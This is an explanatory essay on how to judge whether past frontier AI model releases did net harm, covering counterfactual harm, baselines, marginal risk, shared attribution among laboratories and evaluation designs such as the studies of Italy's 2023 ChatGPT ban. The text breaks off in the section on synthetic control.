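# Did past frontier AI releases do more harm than good? How to judge a model release after the fact

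## What does it mean to say that a release did net harm?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A company releases one when it gives people outside the company access to it, whether they are a few partners or the general public. People disagree about whether past releases did more harm than good. For example, their verdicts differ widely on ChatGPT, the chatbot that the US company OpenAI opened to the public on November 30, 2022.

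OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls the ChatGPT release a "Rorschach test". People who expected AI to arrive in one sudden jump saw the release as a setback for safety, while people who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn. OpenAI takes the second view, arguing that releasing each system in turn teaches developers about misuse and gives society time to adapt.

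Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, blamed ChatGPT's success for near-term hype and said he would rather AI had "stayed more of a scientific level" (Axios, *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*, 2024). A year later he said that other leading laboratories had held back similar systems because of flaws such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). According to Crouse (2025), in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and used it on problems like cancer. He also conceded that nobody, including OpenAI, had fully understood how much value people would get from a chatbot.

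A release did net harm if the people affected were worse off, on balance, than they would have been if the company had done some other specified thing with the same model. We need to specify the alternative because the people in this dispute have different ones in mind, though none of them denies that ChatGPT attracted many users and a lot of money.

### Kinds of release

"Frontier" is relative to a date. GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, was a frontier model then but is very weak by current standards. The ways of releasing such models have changed less. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts them into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, with a trade-off between avoiding concentrated power and limiting risk.

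Restricted release, near the closed end, gives access only to selected organisations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, on April 7, 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities, tests and risks) for the model, which it did not intend to release to the public. It gave access to chosen technology partners so that defenders could get ahead before less careful actors had anything equivalent.

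Most commercial models stay on the company's computers, and customers reach them over the internet through a chat application or an API, an interface that lets customers' own software send requests to the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with the idea of "structured access", in which the developer uses such an interface to enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access.

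A company gives up that control when it releases a model with open weights. It publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and anyone can download and run them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that nobody can recall the copies, and that users can remove the safeguards much more easily than they can with a hosted model.

A staged release can pass through several of these levels. The developer releases successively larger versions, or widens access in planned steps, and looks for trouble in between. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a version in which the developer first gives partners or the public API access, then checks for dangerous abilities and perhaps does more safety training, and publishes the weights only if it is confident that they pose minimal systemic risk. Anthropic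 also widened access to its Mythos-class models in steps, but without publishing weights. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 9, 2026, the company gave Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners who already had the Preview.

A company that hosts its model can keep records of what people do with it, and can switch off a feature and see what changes. After an open-weight release, no one has such records, so fraud and useful work both go largely uncounted. A release can also be compared with other ways of releasing the same model. For example, a critic of an open-weight release may only think the company should have offered the model through an API instead.

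### Harm against a stated alternative

The most widely accepted philosophical account of harm is comparative, meaning that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a mathematical version of this account. It compares what happened after an action with what would have happened, in the same circumstances, under a *default action* that the person asking must specify. The difference counts as harm if the person would have been better off under the default, and as benefit if she would have been worse off.

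Write U for how well off a person is. Harm is then the average of max{0, U(default) − U(release)} over the ways the default world might have gone, and benefit is the same expression with the two terms swapped. Richens and colleagues proved that the two always combine as follows, on average:

outcome with the release − outcome under the default = benefit − harm

That definition covers one person. If we extend it to everyone a release affects, a release did net harm when the left-hand side is below zero. This requires a common scale for deaths, dollars and hours saved, which is hard to construct.

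Benefit and harm should be counted separately because two choices with the same net effect can do different amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues give the example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, a net gain of 30 patients in 100, but doctors prefer treatment 1. It saves 30 patients who would have died and harms none, while treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived without it.

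A model release could easily resemble treatment 2. Suppose it saves millions of people some time and also helps thieves empty the accounts of several thousand others. The net effect may well be positive, even if the people who lost their savings got none of the benefit. Outcome figures alone cannot show how the gains and harms were distributed. The two treatments have identical survival rates, and distinguishing them requires a causal model, an account of how each treatment acts on each patient.

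The choice of default is a weak point, because a careless reviewer can use it to get any answer. Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default and treat it as part of the question. On their account, a bystander who leaves a sick stranger untreated does no harm, because the default for bystanders is to do nothing, but a doctor whose guidelines require treatment does harm by not giving it. Mythos Preview raises the same issue. If the default is that Anthropic keeps the model to itself, a hospital outside the partner programme lost nothing by being excluded. If the default is general release, the hospital lost whatever protection the model would have given it, but also avoided whatever attacks general release would have brought.

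We could compare ChatGPT's release with a world in which OpenAI never released a chatbot, or with one in which it released the same chatbot six months later. In the first comparison, much of the good and harm that chatbots have caused since then counts as an effect of the release. The second includes only the effects of releasing it six months earlier, which might be large or close to zero.

A default must also cover how other people would have acted. In another of the paper's examples, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she had not, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob is no worse off for Alice's theft, yet most people would say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues therefore distinguish two quantities. *Total harm* is calculated on the assumption that Eve would have stolen the clubs if Alice had not, so it is zero. *Direct harm* is calculated with Eve's behaviour fixed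 at what she actually did, which was nothing, so it includes Bob's loss of his clubs. Companies make a similar argument about Eve's role when they defend a release by saying that a rival would soon have released something equivalent (its replaceability). That defence is relevant to total harm, and so to whether the world is worse off, but it is much less useful for settling blame.

OpenAI and the people who saw ChatGPT's release as a setback disagree about the causal model, specifically whether progress is gradual enough for experience with one system to make the next one safer. Hassabis uses an unusual default, a world in which AI stayed in the laboratory. That would have required every other company to hold back, not just OpenAI.

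### Four channels

A release affects people by several routes, and evidence about one of them says little about the rest.

*Acceleration* is the time by which a release brings forward later AI capabilities, through investment, imitation or rivalry. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT appeared, and the AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* judges that ChatGPT probably pushed others to deploy. That is evidence that a product came out sooner, but showing that more capable models also came sooner would take more evidence. The essay *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, about an Anthropic model of 2024, rightly objects that people who call a release "bad for race dynamics" conflate different mechanisms. A rival might release its next model earlier, or might keep to the planned date but do less safety testing. These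 are separate harms and would leave different evidence.

*Misuse* is harm that people do with the model on purpose. For example, a fraudster with poor English might use a chatbot to write a flawless email that pretends to be from a bank. United Nations University's *The Great AI Release* lists this kind of phishing among the downsides of rapid public access. Only the losses that the fraudster could not have caused with older tools count against the release. Policy writers call this added danger *marginal risk*.

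*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from the first system that had it to many others. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its model R1, which, as Bengio and colleagues note, performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. Anyone with enough computing power could then run a model of roughly o1's class outside OpenAI's control. An earlier release can contribute to diffusion because rivals with access to the model can train their own to imitate its outputs, but it takes evidence to show that this happened in a given case.

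*Benefits* are what users and others gain. For example, a developer can adapt an open-weight model to a minority language that lacks such tools, or a doctor can get help with medical notes. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in early 2026. That figure indicates the scale of use, but it doesn't measure how much of the benefit depended on any one release.

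Acceleration and diffusion can each do good or harm, whereas misuse always counts as harm and benefits always count as good. Acceleration can bring forward cures as well as dangers, and diffusion reaches defenders as well as attackers. The channels also overlap, so a careless reviewer could count a fraud committed with a copied model twice, under both diffusion and misuse.

### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

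Suppose that fraud losses double in the year after a release. That outcome is bad, but the release caused it only if losses would have been lower without it, and they may have been doubling already. Even if the release caused the whole increase, the company's decision may have been reasonable if thorough testing beforehand had given no hint of it. People who argue about releases tend to move from saying that the outcome was bad to saying that the release caused it, and then to saying that the company decided badly, without defending each step.

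A reckless decision can also turn out well. Suppose a company has a model that might help amateurs break into hospital computers, and it publishes the weights without testing. With a week of testing, it would have estimated a 10% chance of serious attacks causing 100 units of damage, against a certain benefit of 5 units. The expected result is 5 − (0.1 × 100) = −5, so the company should not have published. But there is a 90% chance that no attacks come. In that case, a reviewer two years later finds a benefit of 5 and no damage, and correctly reports that the release did net good, even though the decision was bad. If the company takes the same gamble with ten models, it has about a 65% chance of at least one disaster.

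People are bad at making this distinction. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told subjects about medical decisions and monetary gambles and how each had turned out. Subjects rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the bias again.

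Outcomes can be indirect evidence about decisions. Baron and Hershey note that a judge who does not know what probabilities the decision maker had in mind may reasonably suspect that an accident that happened was a likely one. Outsiders are often in that position with AI companies because they cannot see internal test results. The more a company publishes at the time of release, as Anthropic did with its system card for Mythos Preview, the less a later judge has to infer from the outcome.

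Hindsight can also make caution look foolish. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 for fear of malicious use, and now cites that decision as an example of "outsized caution" towards a weak system. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi objects to concluding that the decision was stupid without understanding exactly why it was a mistake. The objection is sound, because the fact that GPT-2 proved fairly harmless does not settle what OpenAI should have believed before anyone had used it.

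Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalls in an interview quoted by Fast Company Middle East that colleagues called launching ChatGPT "a bad decision" and said the product was not ready. Willison's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* summarises a press report from early 2023, according to which OpenAI released the chatbot mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies and was then surprised by its success. If that is right, OpenAI expected a rival to release a chatbot if it didn't, which weakens the case that the release caused harm. The company's surprise matters for judging the decision to release, because a critic who faults OpenAI for setting off an investment boom has to show that it could have foreseen the boom in November 2022.

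## What would have happened without the release?

If OpenAI was right to expect a rival chatbot, a world without ChatGPT would still have had chatbots, but somewhat later and from another company. To estimate the release's effect, we need to know how much later the rival would have arrived and how it would have differed from ChatGPT. Nobody can observe this, so a reviewer has to choose a default, which writers on AI risk call a baseline, and estimate how events would have gone under it.

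### Choosing a baseline

The baseline "never released" is ambiguous unless we specify what other companies would have done. Either nobody would ever have released anything similar, or a rival would have released an equivalent some months later. The company itself might also have released the same model later.

If the dispute is about access, the reviewer can compare the actual release with a restricted release on the same date. For example, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access, including through an API, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Someone who thinks Z.AI should have kept the weights private can use the API stage as the baseline. Tse and colleagues, some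 of whom work at Z.AI, argue that developers often choose between such channels, and less often between release and no release.

The baseline can also be a rival's release with better or worse safeguards. A hosted release may have prevented harm if a rival would otherwise have published the weights of an equally strong model.

Companies also have to choose a baseline when they assess a model before release. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four that developers use: human performance, the models available at a past date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use these inconsistently. In one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests comparing a new model with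 a world that has only the best models of 2023. A model could add a lot of risk by that comparison even if it added almost none beyond what competitors' models already posed just before its release.

### The time-shift model

Suppose that a release causes *h* units of harm a month, and that without it somebody would have released an equivalent *D* months later. Once the equivalent arrives, both worlds have such a model and suffer the same monthly harm, so they differ only during the first *D* months:

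effect of the release ≈ D × h + L

*L* is any lasting difference that remains after the equivalent model has arrived. If *D* is 6 months, *h* is 10 units of harm a month and *L* is zero, the release did 60 units of harm. People would suffer 600 units of harm from such models over five years, but the release caused only a tenth of that. The same formula works for benefits.

If monthly harm changes over time, a reviewer who counts only the harm in the first six months can get the wrong answer. Suppose criminals take time to learn what the model can do, so harm is 1 unit in the first month, 2 in the second, and so on until it levels off at 10 a month. Without the release, they would have started learning six months later and stayed six months behind. Once harm has levelled off in both cases, the release has caused six extra months of harm at the full rate, or 60 units. Counting only the first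 six months gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 units, which is correct only if harm depends on the calendar date, for example because it rises with the number of people who own suitable computers.

*L* can be positive or negative. Suppose that defenders would have used a six-month delay to fix the worst software flaws, and that this would have cut the monthly harm from 10 to 8 units for the following two years. Releasing at once then adds 2 × 24 = 48 units of harm, for a total of 108. OpenAI argues for gradual release on the grounds that people who encounter weak systems early cope better with strong ones, which implies that *L* is negative. If early release prevents more than 60 units of later harm, it did net good.

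A release can also change when rivals launch, so the gap between launches may differ from *D*. Suppose a rival launches six months after the release, but would have taken 14 months if the release hadn't prompted it to hurry. Without the release, the world would have had no equivalent until month 14, so *D* is 14 and the harm is 140 units. The four months between ChatGPT and Google's Bard are a good estimate of *D* only if Google would have launched Bard on the same day without ChatGPT. If a release instead discourages a rival that was about to launch, the gap between the actual launches overstates *D*.

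A release that hurries rivals may also make the next generation of models arrive sooner. If that generation arrives two months early and adds 40 units of harm a month, the release is responsible for a further 80 units. That is more than the 60 units from the original model, so speeding up strong models slightly can matter more than giving a weak one a long head start.

In practice *D* is a guess, and using only its most likely value can mislead. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival would have followed in three months, and a 10% chance that nobody would have for five years. The average delay is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 60 = 8.7 months, which gives 87 units of expected harm. A reviewer who uses only the most likely delay, three months, gets 30. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that open-weight models trail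 the frontier by 6 to 12 months. That lag is a rough guide to how long a capability stays exclusive, but it is measured between actual releases, so it has the same problem as the gap between ChatGPT and Bard.

### Marginal risk

The monthly harm *h* should include only the marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made this idea central to the debate about open weights. For example, an open model that accurately describes dangerous pathogens adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

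Their framework has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that existed without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then presents evidence that open models increase the risk despite those defences, considers how easily society could build new defences, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete study may still be right but does not by itself show that open models increased the risk.

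Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases and reached opposite results. In the first, attackers use open models to find flaws in software. Attackers and defenders had used automated tools for this for years, and they knew of no evidence that anyone had done it maliciously with an open model, so they judged the marginal risk low. The second case is sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had already made such images with Photoshop, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of women. But open image models let people with no special skill make pictures of a chosen person, sometimes on a phone, and several incidents had followed. For this case, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences.

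The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and is based on the assumption that better models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models with hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview make that assumption much less reliable, so a reviewer of a recent release cannot simply reuse the rating.

Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines, including release through an API. They warn against assuming that a closed release would have been safe, since users can sometimes bypass an API's safeguards. If half of the fraud committed with an open model would also have succeeded with a hosted version, publishing the weights caused only the other half.

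Estimating *h* usually means estimating the old risk first. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes breaking an attack into steps and using historical rates, past incidents and expert advice to estimate how each step would go if attackers had no language models. The analyst then estimates how much the models add to the risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) expresses companies' thresholds for hacking ability as additional expected harm per year under different release conditions. That is close to the quantity the time-shift model needs, but the paper's numbers are illustrative guesses.

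Marginal risk is only part of judging a release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits, count the harm of *not* releasing a model, or cover dangers that nobody has foreseen. A later reviewer can consider some of those dangers, because they will have emerged by then.

### How small increments compound

Bengio and colleagues warn that successive releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each one looks acceptable. If ten releases each raise the risk by 5% over its level the day before that release, the risk ends up about 63% above where it started (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Ten reviewers who each compared one release with the day before could all correctly report a 5% increase and still miss the cumulative increase.

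This happens because the baseline moves. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. This is easy to exploit. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can lower the marginal risk of each release by taking smaller steps, without slowing its overall pace. A rule that forbids any release from adding more than 5% to the existing risk would block a single release that adds 63%, but it would allow ten releases that add 5% each, which compound to the same increase.

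One reply is that each decision can still only be judged by the difference it makes. The company deciding on the tenth release cannot undo the other nine. If it holds back, the risk stays about 55% above the starting level instead of 63%, so its decision controls only the last 8 points. That seems right about what the tenth company can change, and blaming it for all 63 points would be a mistake. The reply is much weaker when one company makes several of the releases, because that company can foresee its own later releases. The reply also gives no reason to think that the total is acceptable. To limit the total, somebody has to set a rule for all ten releases.

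The 63% figure also holds only if defences do not improve. If defenders cut the risk by 5% after each release, the risk ends about 2% below where it started. A reviewer can address most of these problems by reporting two numbers, the change in risk since the day before the release and the change since a fixed date. If the change since the fixed date keeps growing while the change from each release stays small, the increments are compounding faster than defences improve.

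### Two laboratories ready at once

Suppose laboratories A and B finish equivalent models in the same month and both release them. A third laboratory would have released an equivalent model a year later. Such models cause 10 units of harm a month, however many laboratories offer them. If A had held back, B's release would have caused the same harm, so A's release made no difference to the total. The same is true of B. But if both had held back, the world would have avoided 12 × 10 = 120 units of harm.

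Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, meaning it has more than one sufficient cause. Under the ordinary test of causation, an action caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened "but for" that action. By that test, neither laboratory caused the harm here, although together they caused all of it.

One way to divide the harm among the laboratories is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. If the laboratories release their models one after another, each one's share is the harm its release adds, averaged over every possible order, and the shares always add up to the joint total. A adds 120 units if it goes first and nothing if it goes second, so its share is 60, and B's is the same.

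The laboratories may be ready to release at different times. Suppose B is ready six months after A, and the third laboratory six months after B. A alone would bring the harm forward by 12 months, and B alone by 6. At 10 units of harm a month, A adds 120 units if it is counted first and 60 if it is counted after B.

| | But-for effect of A | But-for effect of B | Shapley share of A | Shapley share of B |
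|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ready in the same month | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B ready six months after A | 60 | 0 | 90 | 30 |

A developer's marginal risk and its Shapley share can differ greatly when the danger is severe. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to build one has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. But because the three are identical, they split the total equally, and each one's Shapley share is about 30 points.

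Courts have faced this problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues describe a miner who works at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can argue that its own precautions would not have saved him. Courts in some jurisdictions drop the but-for test and hold every company liable.

Shapley values also have a weakness, because they depend on who we count. If a third laboratory had been ready in the same month as A and B, A's share would fall from 60 to 40, although A did nothing differently. Including the investors and the chip makers would change A's share again. The but-for effect is the right measure of whether one release left the world worse off, and a Shapley share can badly mislead on that question. Shared attribution is more useful for deciding who should pay for the damage, or for judging what an industry did as a whole.

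### "Someone else would have done it"

A company that defends a release in this way is claiming that *D* was small. A small *D* reduces the harm the release caused, but not to zero. If a rival was one month behind, the release still caused a month of harm. The defence also holds only if the rival's model was about as capable, with access as wide and safeguards no better, and if the rival's release date did not depend on the company's release.

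The argument also applies to benefits. If a rival would have launched an equivalent chatbot six months later, the company can claim credit only for the time users saved during those six months. A defender who counts all the good since the launch but only six months of the harm is using two baselines.

The claim can also be circular. Two laboratories may each release a model because each expects the other to do so. Both predictions then come true, and the but-for effect of each release is near zero. But if the laboratories could have agreed to wait, a reviewer should also report the combined effect of both releases, because an agreement could have prevented it.

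Several companies have written versions of the argument into their safety policies. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for frontier models, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors' models. The marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

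Meta's February 2025 framework used something close to a pure but-for test. A model reached the "critical" level only if a specified threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. This test fails badly when any one of several causes would be enough to produce the harm. For example, if two available models could each help a terrorist build the same weapon, neither is necessary, so neither counts as critical.

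Williams and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a company can safely match a careless rival. For misuse to stay constant, criminals must already know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The companies' case is weaker for accidents, because if a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second careless chatbot exposes more people to it, whatever the first one does. After a release, a reviewer could check some of this, for example by seeing whether criminals banned from one service moved to another.

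Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. By 2025, the policy also allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. The February 2026 version dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

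Anthropic justifies this by arguing that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It says this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much a pause would slow the frontier and on what the careful developer would have done with its position. The policy's introduction estimates neither. Anthropic has also committed to following its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is better than a clause that only lets a company relax, because it gives rivals a reason to be careful. But Anthropic would still need to verify what its rivals are doing, and companies often keep the details of their safeguards secret.

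## Which methods of policy evaluation can measure the effect of a release?

Economists and medical researchers who study a new law or drug also need to know what would have happened without it. They estimate this from something they can observe, such as an earlier trend or a neighbouring country where the law did not apply. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that this substitute resembles what would have happened.

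Checking that a model performs well after release does not replace comparing outcomes with and without the release. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to predict which cancer patients will die soon, and stops giving those patients radiotherapy. Fast-growing tumours shorten life but also respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would help most. They die early, as the model predicted, so its accuracy stays high. The harm shows up only if someone compares their survival with survival under the old policy.

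### Interrupted time series

The simplest design extends the trend from before a release and compares it with what happened afterwards. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, applied it to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They used weekly data from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. For a single group of users, their model is:

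Y = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × post + β₃ × time after + error

Y could be the number of questions the group asks in a week. β₀ is its starting level, and β₁ is the weekly trend before the release. "Post" is 0 before the release and 1 after it, so β₂ is any sudden jump or drop at the release. "Time after" counts the weeks since the release, so β₃ is the change in the weekly trend. Leaving out the β₂ and β₃ terms gives the projection for a world without ChatGPT, and the estimated effect *t* weeks after the release is β₂ + β₃ × *t*.

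Suppose the number of questions a group asks each week was already falling by 2 a week. At the release it drops by 50, and then it falls by 5 a week. Forty weeks later the group asks 250 fewer questions a week than just before the release, but it would have asked 80 fewer anyway if the earlier trend had continued. The estimated effect is −50 − (3 × 40) = −170 questions a week.

Kim and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, people who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more, while people who had mostly answered questions answered fewer. To attribute these changes to ChatGPT, we have to assume that the old trends would have continued without it and that nothing else affected them at the same time. A slump in hiring programmers that began in the same month would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

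Researchers can test the first assumption. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) examines the long dash that many readers associate with AI writing, using 69,632 papers from medRxiv, a server where health researchers post papers before peer review. The share of papers with at least one in the Discussion section rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT's release to 11.58% after it. Czuma then repeated the comparison using only papers from before ChatGPT, with a false release date of June 30, 2021, and found a change of just 0.13 percentage points. The dash also hardly spread in sections that authors rarely polish, such as the Acknowledgments. A general drift in fashion is therefore an unlikely explanation, though Czuma accepts that the design cannot prove that AI caused the rise.

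The share did not jump when ChatGPT came out. It stayed near 4% throughout 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. By then researchers had many chatbots to choose from, so the result is much better evidence about AI writing tools in general than about the release of ChatGPT.

The design works best when people react within days and the outcome can be traced to one product. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) applied it to daily posts in an online community of people with AI companions, using OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 as the dividing point. A sudden change in that community's mood is easier to link to GPT-5 than a gradual rise in fraud is to any particular model.

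### Difference-in-differences

Adding a comparison group helps to remove the effect of other events. The estimate is the change in the affected group minus the change in the comparison group:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

If output falls from 100 to 90 in a country that loses access to a tool, and from 100 to 96 in a country that keeps it, the estimated effect of losing the tool is −10 − (−4) = −6. This estimate is right if output in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which economists call the parallel trends assumption, and if the first country's loss of access did not affect output in the second.

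Italy provided a rare chance to use this design on ChatGPT. Its data protection authority blocked the chatbot at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned on April 28. Researchers compared software developers in Italy with developers elsewhere in Europe, using public records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. The main results come from three papers: *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023); the paper that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024); and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025).

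| Study | Developers | Comparison countries | Main comparison | Result for Italy during the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Two working days before and after | Software releases down about 50% among developers who listed an employer or other organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No clear overall change in output; a rise among less experienced developers |
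| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Productivity down 6.4% overall and 15.2% among novices |

The 50% drop was in the chance that a developer published a finished version of some software on a given day, which was only about 2.4% to begin with. The same developers showed no clear change in their total activity, and the drop disappeared after two working days.

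Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) found that developers in Italy closed fewer "issues" (reports of bugs and other tasks) after the country banned ChatGPT. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The evidence for the rise in output is weak after correction for the number of outcomes tested, but the result on accepted changes remains statistically significant. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to faulty code from ChatGPT.

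Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners, and argue that four days is too short to see how software work changes. The short window can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate that productivity fell 7.9% in the first week of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a similar pattern when they counted developers' actions instead of only recording whether there were any. The studies used different comparison countries and defined beginners differently, but it is unclear whether either difference explains the conflict. The ban therefore gives some evidence that losing ChatGPT slowed developers down, but it doesn't settle whether beginners gained or lost.

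One result in *Beyond Code* is hard to explain as an effect of access to ChatGPT. Developers in Italy reviewed and discussed each other's work about as much during the ban as before it, and then 9.6% more after it ended. *Beyond Code* attributes the increase to ChatGPT, but Italians also had ChatGPT before the ban, so regaining it should only have returned them to their earlier level.

### How the ban leaked

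Many Italians got around the block. The easiest way was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries. Google searches about VPNs rose by 52.2 percentage points on Google's normalised scale on April 3, the first working day of the ban, and by an average of 20.6 points over the working week. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9%.

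In this experiment Italy is the group without ChatGPT, so every Italian who kept using it makes the two groups more alike:

measured effect = true effect × (1 − share who got around the ban)

If a quarter of Italian developers carried on as before, a measured drop of 6.4% would mean a drop of about 8.5% among those who lost access. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out a large bias by looking only at the first week, when they expected few people to be using VPNs. This is a poor test, because searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day.

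Leaks can also push the estimate the other way. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) thought the brief fall in software releases probably happened because setting up a VPN takes time. If so, the fall measures the nuisance of a sudden ban more than the usefulness of ChatGPT.

Substitutes matter for the same reason. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither was available, and their account is more convincing because they give later European launch dates, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. Italians did still have GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool. Productivity fell by 5.2% in projects whose programming languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects whose languages it didn't. The authors treat these declines as similar, and the estimates are too imprecise to tell them apart, but we would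 expect a smaller decline in the supported languages if some developers had switched to Copilot.

### When both groups have the model

Most releases have no equivalent of the Italian ban, so researchers often compare groups that a model affects to different degrees. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses where students could easily hand their work to a chatbot with courses where they could not, before and after autumn 2022. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compares authors from institutions in different language settings. The paper warns that its estimate is not the effect of adopting ChatGPT, since ChatGPT reached both groups.

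What such a design measures is the gap between two effects:

estimate = effect on the more exposed group − effect on the less exposed group

Suppose chatbots raise losses from email fraud by 10% and losses from telephone fraud by 6%. Comparing the two gives a difference of 4 percentage points. If chatbots raised both by 10%, the difference would be zero, and a careless reader would conclude that chatbots had no effect on fraud.

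A comparison group that cannot use the model avoids this problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students spent less and less time on online maths problems after ChatGPT appeared, but response times on supervised assessments did not change. This makes it much less likely that students had simply become faster at maths.

### Synthetic control

Sometimes no single country or group resembles the affected one closely enough. Synthetic control builds a substitute out of several, which researchers call donors. It gives each donor a weight, and chooses the weights so that the mix follows the affected unit as closely as possible before the event:

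predicted outcome = w₁ × donor 1 + w₂ × donor 2 + …

effect = actual outcome − predicted outcome

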